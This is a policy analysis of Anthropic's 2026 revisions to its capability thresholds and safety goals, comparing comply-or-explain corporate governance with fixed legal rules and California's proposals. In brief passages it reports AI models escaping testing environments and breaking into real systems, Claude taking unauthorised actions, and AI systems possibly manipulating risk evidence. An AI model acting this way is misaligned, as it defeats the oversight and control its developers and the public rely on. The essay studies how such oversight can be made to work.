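Anthropic revised its policy four more times between April and July 2026. Its August risk report has a section on policy changes since the previous report, and that section starts with two capability thresholds.

| Threshold | February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New chemical or biological weapons | AI could "significantly help" a team with some resources and expertise make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19 | AI could "functionally substitute" for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, letting a well-resourced team make weapons at least comparable to COVID-19 |
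| Automated AI research | A model could fit two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | Models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or Anthropic observes or expects a doubled pace that is plausibly due to automation |

Anthropic changed the weapons threshold on 26 May. It wrote in its changelog that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern", a reason any developer could give for changing any threshold. To meet the new threshold, a model has to replace an expert, which is much harder than helping one, as the old wording required. But the weapon can be less destructive than before, because it now has to be comparable to COVID-19 rather than "far beyond" it.

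According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report states that Anthropic's models may give significant uplift to the relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. Significant uplift sounds a lot like the old threshold, which was whether a model could "significantly help". This does not show that the models had crossed the old threshold, because the old text also required a worse catastrophe. Readers needed Anthropic to apply both versions to the same models and publish both results. If the models had crossed the old threshold, Anthropic would have had to extend its ASL-3 protections to a wider range of uses.

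The old wording also remains on Anthropic's (2026) roadmap page, updated on 19 October, where the company still promises the wider protections once its models can "significantly help" such teams. The passage is in a section dated February, so the company probably forgot to update it. Until it does, its published documents give two different triggers for the same safeguards.

The threshold for automated research changed twice. In April, Anthropic explained that the February wording could mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers, and that Anthropic had meant the pace of progress. The two are different because twice as much research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years multiply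 to 9 × 9 = 81, so a developer going at double the pace would achieve a gain of about 81 times in one year, not 18.

On its website, Anthropic called the April changes minor. In the changelog, it wrote that they were mostly clarifications but that the new definition involved "some substantive changes". Anyone checking a revision should read both descriptions.

In July, Anthropic dealt with a harder case, in which a chip shortage would have halved the pace of AI progress but AI research tools kept it at its normal level. Progress would then be twice as fast as it would have been without the tools, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, which was meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, because a steady pace gives less reason to expect that. It admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

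This explanation is much better than the one for the weapons threshold because it describes a specific case and gives an argument. But the same document also warns that by the time research is automated, AI systems might be doing much of the analysis behind Anthropic's risk assessments and might manipulate the evidence. A company that relies on AI to keep progress at a normal pace would face that danger too, without meeting the revised threshold.

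Anthropic made this change on 8 July, a week before it fixed the set of models for its August report. In November, it announced that it had met the revised threshold. The timing of the change looks suspicious, but if Anthropic changed the wording to avoid the threshold, it gained at most four months.

Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic dated its safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2 one day before the announcement. In that report, the company judged that the model fell short of the threshold, but called this judgement uncertain. The report and the announcement can both be true, because the report covers one model and the announcement covers the company's expected progress.

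But Anthropic promises a full external review only when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as a model that crosses this threshold. In February the threshold concerned what a model could do. It now also covers the company's expected pace, so Anthropic could meet it without having any model that triggers the review. Anthropic may not intend this very literal reading, and it could rule it out with one sentence.

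Other changes in the same months made Anthropic easier to check. The Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request an external review and approve the reviewers, although The Next Web reported that the Trust had not yet requested one. Anthropic also has to disclose when it redacts a public report. But it now has to show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, instead of to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic said some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

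### The archive of former goals

Anthropic has promised to try not to make the non-binding goals in its safety roadmap less ambitious "because we simply can't execute". Its log of changes had 12 entries by 19 October, and *Previous goals* (2026) gives the full text of each goal that Anthropic completed, changed or dropped.

One of Anthropic's goals was to list, by 15 May, what it would need to work under extreme security, with a first estimate of the costs. On 5 May, it postponed the deadline to 30 September. It explained that it had reassigned the staff to a broader set of security improvements that it expected to do more good sooner, and that it had come to doubt whether isolated networks were feasible within a year or two. This explanation would score well on the scoring sheet for explanations, because Anthropic named the substitute work, gave a new date and published the explanation before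 the old deadline passed.

In October, Anthropic marked the goal as completed. It wrote in a note that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" but had not focused on physical security controls, which the original text included. A reader who saw only the word "completed" would have missed this, but the archive makes it easy to find.

A goal about data retention ended less clearly. Anthropic finished an internal report in March and promised either to set a further goal or to announce that it wouldn't. In May it announced that it would not set one, saying that "other internal processes" would keep the work moving, which nobody outside the company can check.

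The largest retreat was from a goal involving Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how it wants its models to behave. In February the company set a goal, due on 1 October, of regularly checking a representative sample of its training data against the constitution and thoroughly testing its methods for detecting misaligned models. It retired the goal on 19 October. It reported that the data check had found nothing its other reviews missed, so it no longer ran the check routinely. It also admitted testing its detection methods less extensively than intended.

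The reason for ending the data check is specific and sensible, at least if the other reviews are good. The reason for retiring the whole goal is weaker. Anthropic wrote that it was reflecting on which goals were most effective for alignment, and gave no date for a replacement. Three weeks later it announced that it had met the threshold for automated research. Its roadmap lists consistent measures for upholding the constitution among the things it expected to have in place by the time it met that threshold. Anthropic has not dropped the subject, since it still promises in the policy itself to assess its models' behaviour systematically.

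The archive also records successes, which matters because companies would have good reason not to keep one that showed only failures. Anthropic wanted an automated method that could find ways around its biological weapons filters at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. It compared the two on eight questions for each of three generations of filters. The automated method did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other, and the company closed the goal almost three months early.

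Section 406 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act produced hardly any disclosures of this quality. Anthropic's archive shows that a developer can publish its old promises beside its reasons for changing them, without any law requiring it. But Anthropic is only one company, and it has more reason than most to appear candid, so other developers may not do the same.

### How to tell a revision from a hidden departure

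A revision hides a departure if the developer changes the rule so that something it has already done, or is about to do, counts as compliance. Outsiders seldom know why a developer changed a rule, but they can check the circumstances of the change. The steps below are inferred from the cases above and are untested.

1. Find the old text and mark every difference, instead of relying on the developer's summary. If the developer has removed the old text, look for an archived copy and treat the removal as a bad sign.
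2. Work out the direction of each change separately. One sentence can make a threshold harder to reach in one respect and easier in another.
3. Compare the date with the nearest release, deadline, test result or reporting date. A change that loosens a rule just before the rule would have applied needs a better reason than one made a year earlier.
4. Check whether outsiders saw the new text before it took effect, and whether they had time to object.
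5. Apply the old rule to what the developer does next. If the conduct would have broken it, judge the justification as an explanation for a departure, using the same scoring sheet.

The fifth step matters most because it doesn't require anyone to guess at motives. If the developer changed twenty working days to ten and then gave its team ten, it departed from the old rule by ten days, and the team had that much less time to find a flaw even though the new rule allowed it.

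| Anthropic's change | Timing | Direction | Did its conduct fail the old rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing interval, October 2024 | After a missed deadline | Looser | Yes, by three days, as it admitted |
| Security against insiders, May 2025 | Eight days before the standard took effect | Looser | Outsiders can't tell |
| Commitment to pause, February 2026 | Two weeks after it found a threshold hard to rule out | Looser | No clear sign of it |
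| Weapons threshold, May 2026 | Seven weeks before a reporting date | Mixed | Possibly |
| Research threshold, July 2026 | One week before the same date | Mixed | Unclear, because the old wording was ambiguous |
| Constitution goal, October 2026 | 18 days after the target date | Looser | Partly, as it admitted |

Anthropic's record is weakest on prior notice. Its policy requires it to publish a new version on or before the day that version takes effect, which is much better than California's rule, which allows publication up to 30 days afterwards. But the entries on its website generally carry the same date as the new version, and the company does not appear to have published any of these changes as a draft for comment.

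A developer that wants people to trust its revisions could delay the ones that loosen a rule. It might publish them 30 days before they take effect and keep the old rule for any model it has already started testing. Stricter rules could apply at once. The developer would then have no reason to rewrite its policy in response to a competitor's launch next week, because the change would take effect too late to help. It would sometimes have to follow a rule it had correctly judged to be foolish. In such cases it could depart from the rule openly and explain why, but SB 53 makes that a violation. California could fix this by treating a prompt and full explanation as a reason to reduce the penalty. The act arguably allows this already, because the size of the penalty depends on the severity of the violation.

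A patient developer could still get around all of this. It knows its release plans a year ahead, while outsiders learn of them only in the last few weeks. If it loosens a rule in the spring to accommodate a model it will release in the autumn, it can give ample notice and the change will seem unrelated to the model. Outsiders would then have to rely on someone still comparing new models with the old text.

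## Deciding which commitments no explanation can excuse

A developer can give ample notice, publish honest reasons and still release a model that puts people in danger. For some commitments, the safest rule may be that no explanation can excuse a departure. UK company law already has rules like this. A listed company may appoint its former finance director as chair if it explains why, but it can't publish unaudited accounts, whatever its explanation.

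### When an explanation is enough

Letting the retailer explain its appointment instead of following the rule is fairly safe. A rule that suits most companies may not suit one that is halfway through a refinancing designed by its candidate for chair. Shareholders would lose most from a bad chair, and they can read the company's reasons and vote, even if many don't bother. A bad chair also tends to do damage over months or years, which gives shareholders time to notice and replace the chair.

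The case for flexibility is weaker if any one of these conditions is missing. If the same practice suits every company, an exception has little value. Arcot and colleagues used this argument to support making two rules on board composition compulsory. If the people at risk can't act on the reasons, publishing them only warns those people of what is coming. If the mistake is permanent, or does its harm within hours, even a reader with the power to intervene will be too late.

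A law can fill some of these gaps by giving an official the power that the public lacks, or by making a company publish its reasons earlier. But no disclosure rule can reverse a permanent mistake, so where the harm is severe, whether a mistake can be reversed should probably count for most. This test is an inference from how the corporate system works, and no governance code sets it out.

### Testing four AI commitments

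| Commitment | Does good practice vary? | Can those at risk read the reasons and act? | Can a mistake be undone? | Is there time to respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a risk report on schedule | Somewhat | Partly: anyone can see that it is late, but few can do much about it | Usually | Usually |
| Running a named evaluation | Yes | Rarely | Yes, before release | Yes, before release |
| Securing model weights | The methods vary, but the need doesn't | No | No | No |
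| Withholding a model above a capability threshold until it has adequate safeguards | Hardly | No | Only in part | Very little |

Comply-or-explain suits reporting deadlines. If a developer publishes a report three weeks late because its staff were dealing with a break-in, readers can judge that reason and still get the report. The delay matters more if the developer releases a new model in the meantime, so the rule could require the report before any major release.

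A commitment to run a named evaluation commits a developer both to testing the model and to using a particular test. Developers have good reasons to change which test they use, because tests go out of date and models learn to recognise them. Anthropic once replaced tasks named in its policy without updating the text, and an explanation at the time would have been enough. An explanation can't replace testing altogether, however. In the dispute over Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google could reasonably have defended using a different evaluation from the one people expected, but not using none. The choice of test can therefore stay flexible, but the duty to complete an adequate one before release should be fixed.

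A commitment to secure model weights fails almost every test for accepting an explanation instead of compliance. A thief can copy the weights and pass them on, and nobody can recover every copy. The public also can't judge a developer's reasons for weak security, because an honest account of the weakness would help the next thief. A fixed rule could state which attackers the developer must keep out and leave the methods to its engineers. Anthropic's 2025 revision on insiders changed the list of attackers, which is the part that most needs to stay fixed.

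It is hard to see why one developer could safely release a model that has crossed a threshold but lacks adequate safeguards when others could not. The best argument is that a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, so one more release adds little harm, but every developer after the first could make the same argument. If the developer publishes the weights, it can never recall the model. Otherwise it can cut off access, but it can't undo any harm already done.

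There can also be too little time to publish and debate an explanation. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes how models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others escaped internal testing environments during one summer, in some cases breaking into real systems. OpenAI then introduced monitoring designed to alert its safety staff within 30 minutes and automatically pause the activity if they can't resolve the alert in that time (Fortune, 2026).

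### How company law drew the line

Lawmakers have taken several matters out of comply-or-explain, usually after a scandal or a public row.

The UK did this with directors' pay. In 1995, after anger over executive pay at newly privatised utilities, the Greenbury committee wrote a code on directors' pay but let boards decide whether to put their pay policies to a shareholder vote. Few did. Pay kept rising, and in 2002 the government made quoted companies hold an advisory vote every year. In May 2003, GlaxoSmithKline became the first FTSE 100 company to lose one, when shareholders objected to the payoff its chief executive could receive under a two-year notice period. The company had defended that notice period at length a year earlier, in what Arcot and colleagues classed as a good explanation. It later cut the period to one year.

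After more shareholder revolts in 2012, the government decided that advisory votes were too weak. Since October 2013, quoted companies have needed majority support for their pay policy at least once every three years. Directors had been writing the explanations for their own pay, so Parliament gave shareholders the power to reject the policy, though it did not cap pay.

Audit committees, which the Cadbury committee recommended in 1992, later became a legal requirement. After Enron collapsed, the US Congress required listed companies to have fully independent ones. The EU followed in 2006, after the collapse of the Italian dairy company Parmalat, with a directive that generally required an audit committee with at least one independent member. The UK code continued to set a higher standard than the directive, which partly answers the Cadbury committee's worry that companies would aim only for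 what a statute required.

A comply-or-explain provision can quickly become compulsory. In 2012 the FRC added a provision that the largest companies should put their audit out to tender at least every ten years. Auditors had approved banks' accounts shortly before the 2008 crisis, and some companies had kept the same auditor for decades. By 2014 a UK competition order and an EU regulation had made tendering at least every ten years compulsory.

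Mandatory requirements can also be loosened later. Until July 2024, UK listing rules required shareholders to approve large deals between a company and its directors or biggest investors before they went ahead. The FCA dropped the vote, partly to attract more listings to London, and now relies on board approval, an adviser's opinion that the terms are fair, and disclosure. A state that wants to keep AI developers could face similar pressure to relax its safety requirements.

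In pay and audit, the people explaining a departure stood to gain from it, and shareholders often discovered the problem after the money was gone. A developer explaining why it should release a model early has the same conflict of interest. But lawmakers mostly waited for a scandal before making rules, which is more tolerable when the losses are mainly financial.

### California's case for fixed lines

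California began with something closer to disclosure. SB 53 lets developers design their own safety practices and requires them to publish the results, an approach first outlined in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that in September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom, alarmed by incidents of AI agents acting without permission, ordered new safety rules and revived parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024.

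The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. The state's summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), proposes that the state, "not companies themselves", should set baseline standards for all AI companies. Independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and could cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI. The argument is that companies can't be left to police themselves when their models are already breaking into outside systems, and that the risk of catastrophe will grow if oversight doesn't keep up with the technology.

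The proposal on shutdown shows the move from explaining to complying most clearly. An analysis for the California Assembly described the shutdown clause in an earlier draft of SB 53 as "a disclosure requirement only", so a developer that could not shut down its own model could apparently have complied by disclosing that. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the new recommendations would require developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut them down. The recommendations would also cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

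The state would use its shutdown power when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, so the company would normally get the first chance to act. That seems sensible, because its engineers will know the system best. But the power then depends on officials learning of the problem in time, so the shorter reporting deadline matters.

None of this is law yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly with the legislature from January. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI praised the recommendations in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), but noted that they do not specify who selects and pays the auditors. The baseline standards also still have to be written, and a standard requiring developers to keep risk "acceptable" would be no firmer than OpenAI's own document.

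### Two arguments for flexibility

Dean Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, defends SB 53 for not prescribing standards in such a fast-moving field, and thinks that people who build the technology should take the lead. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, argues that acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting leaves people exposed. The report describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules and says it should not be the final one.

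Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated research twice in 2026, which is decent evidence for Ball's position. If California had copied the February wording into a statute, developers and officials might have spent months arguing over what it meant.

But a legislature can set a goal without writing the test. Gallagher describes a proposal by Gillian Hadfield, who later served on California's expert panel, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would define the outcomes it wants and license competing private bodies to work out the technical methods. Those bodies could update a biology test in a week. Ball's side could fairly reply that competing bodies might attract clients by being lenient, and that even with an outcome such as "no significant help with biological weapons", someone would still have to decide what counts as significant.

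Holden Karnofsky's objection to Anthropic's original policy is about honesty. He argues that the policy created pressure to find that models lacked dangerous abilities, because finding such abilities could have forced a commercially devastating slowdown while competitors carried on. If the pressure is real, a strict rule can make the test results less trustworthy, and the public may lose both the protection of the rule and the warning that reliable tests would give.

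Later events fit this argument. Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research only after dropping its commitment to pause, when the announcement was much less likely to force a delay. But METR's review and the legal risks of a share filing could also explain the announcement.

Supporters of fixed lines can answer that the pressure comes from letting a developer decide a question when one answer could cost it billions in sales. An independent tester would not lose those sales. If the rule also covered competitors, a developer that stopped would lose less ground to them. Gallagher argues that Anthropic's commitment failed because it applied to Anthropic alone.

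Some of the pressure would then fall on the testers. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers so that developers want to keep working with them. California's panel therefore suggests that state officials might assign the evaluations, according to Lost Coast Outpost.

Competition from abroad is harder to deal with. In June 2026, Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would only change who leads, and that a credible slowdown would need leading developers in several countries to stop on the same terms and verify that the others had stopped (Quartz, 2026). This is a strong argument against expecting California to slow the whole field, but a much weaker one against requiring working safeguards before anyone in California can use a dangerous model, because that rule could apply to every developer selling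 there.

Ball is persuasive about who should write the test procedures, and Karnofsky about who should not judge the results. But neither argument gives a developer a good reason to release a model after a competent outsider has found that it exceeds the threshold and lacks adequate safeguards.

### Exceptions with conditions attached

Between a fixed line and a free choice, a rule could allow departures on stricter terms than comply-or-explain does.

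A rule could require the developer to publish its reasons before a departure takes effect. Readers would have time to consider the reasons but no power to stop the departure. A proposed ballot initiative, summarised in the California Attorney General's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026), would require companies to notify a new state commission before expanding the capabilities of their systems. Such notice is most useful when the body receiving it can also block the change.

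Approval by an outside body supplies that power. The body needs a deadline and enough expertise to judge the request, or developers will lose weeks waiting for an answer. The rule also has to specify what happens if the body misses the deadline. If silence counts as consent, a developer has a reason to send its most complicated request to an already overloaded office.

Automatic expiry ends a departure on a set date unless somebody renews it. This would help with the British companies that repeated the same explanation year after year, and with the Mauritian company that kept promising a whistleblowing policy. It does little to reduce the risk from dangerous models, because even a one-week exception can allow permanent harm on its first day.

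The remaining option is to require a substitute safeguard that protects people at least as well as the original. Only this design maintains the level of protection the developer promised. But it is hard to measure whether two safeguards protect people equally well. Twenty days of outside testing and a filter on dangerous questions, for example, do different things, and no common unit exists for comparing them. Still, any exception to a commitment to secure weights or withhold dangerous models should probably require an equal substitute, with notice, approval and expiry as checks on whether it is equal.

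### An exception worked through

Suppose a developer wants to release after ten working days of outside testing instead of twenty, and the law allows this only if a reviewer assigned by the state agrees that the public will be at least as well protected.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 1 June | The developer publishes its reasons and requests an exception. It offers its filter as the substitute, which stopped 480 of 500 dangerous questions in its own tests. The outside team begins work. |
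| Friday 5 June | The reviewer tries 500 harder questions. The filter stops 430, and the reviewer rejects it as a substitute. |
| Monday 8 June | The developer offers to send anything touching on biology to its previous model, which has already had twenty days of outside testing. |
| Friday 12 June | The reviewer tests this arrangement and approves it until 30 June. If the reviewer had not answered by today, the request would have failed. |
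| Monday 15 June | The developer releases the new model for everything except biology. |
| Friday 26 June | The outside team finishes its twentieth day. |
| Tuesday 30 June | The exception expires. If the team has found no serious flaw, the new model can answer biology questions. If it has, or if the developer has not published the result, the developer must withdraw the new model until it has dealt with the problem. |

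Without an exception, the developer could have released the whole model on Monday 29 June. The exception gets most of the model to customers two weeks sooner, in time for the competitor's launch.

The reviewer does not consider the competitor's launch when deciding. A shareholder reading the retailer's explanation judges whether the reasons are good enough, but this reviewer judges only whether people are as safe as the developer promised. The published reasons are still useful because they show the public why the developer wanted the exception and how often it asks for one.

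The substitute still needs software that recognises biology questions, and users will learn to disguise them. But this software can be much more cautious than a filter, because someone who asks a harmless question about yeast still gets an answer from the older model. A reviewer has to judge whether that makes the substitute as good as ten more days of testing, and will sometimes get it wrong when working to a deadline.

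Developers also have an incentive to request an exception every time, because a developer that is refused can still release on 29 June as if it had never asked. The law could limit each developer to one exception a year, or charge enough for each request to pay for the review.

### Anthropic's pause in November 2026

Anthropic has recently held back models without such a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published by its chief executive on 30 November, describes several steps that some news reports treated as one. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers, the systems that detect misuse, were not yet good enough for them. It had limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring, as Johnson reports. It had also postponed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November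 to January.

The postponement did not follow any particular incident, and Amodei said it would last longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei called even six weeks substantial, because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had also paused some training earlier in the year after Claude took unauthorised actions (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).

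These decisions are evidence that a developer can restrain itself without a binding rule. They also weaken the argument Anthropic made in June, at least for short and partial pauses, since it has now made some alone and accepted the disadvantages. Investors did not punish it either, and its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. But the shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) mentions rumours that weekend of a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Investors may have been buying because they thought the unreleased technology was powerful.

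The release pause is weaker evidence than it first appears, because it may not have been entirely voluntary. Anthropic's policy commits it to maintain or improve on protections that include filters against dangerous requests, and releasing stronger models with inadequate filters might have made that promise hard to keep. Mowshowitz argues more generally in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice because of circumstances outsiders can't easily see.

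Anthropic also decides when its classifiers are good enough, and Amodei's announcement gave outsiders no test for checking that decision. The company had just raised $81 billion in its share offering, so it could afford to wait. A developer that was short of money and falling behind would face a much harder choice, and it would not have to follow Anthropic's example.

Amodei's essay goes beyond voluntary restraint and calls for legislation that would stop developers from training or deploying models above certain thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. It also proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Nolan reports that Anthropic will try this voluntarily, but with a wait of 14 days. A first trial may reasonably be short, and Anthropic could extend it. Anthropic has just shown unusual restraint,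 but for now it is volunteering for less than a quarter of the wait it wants the law to impose on everyone.
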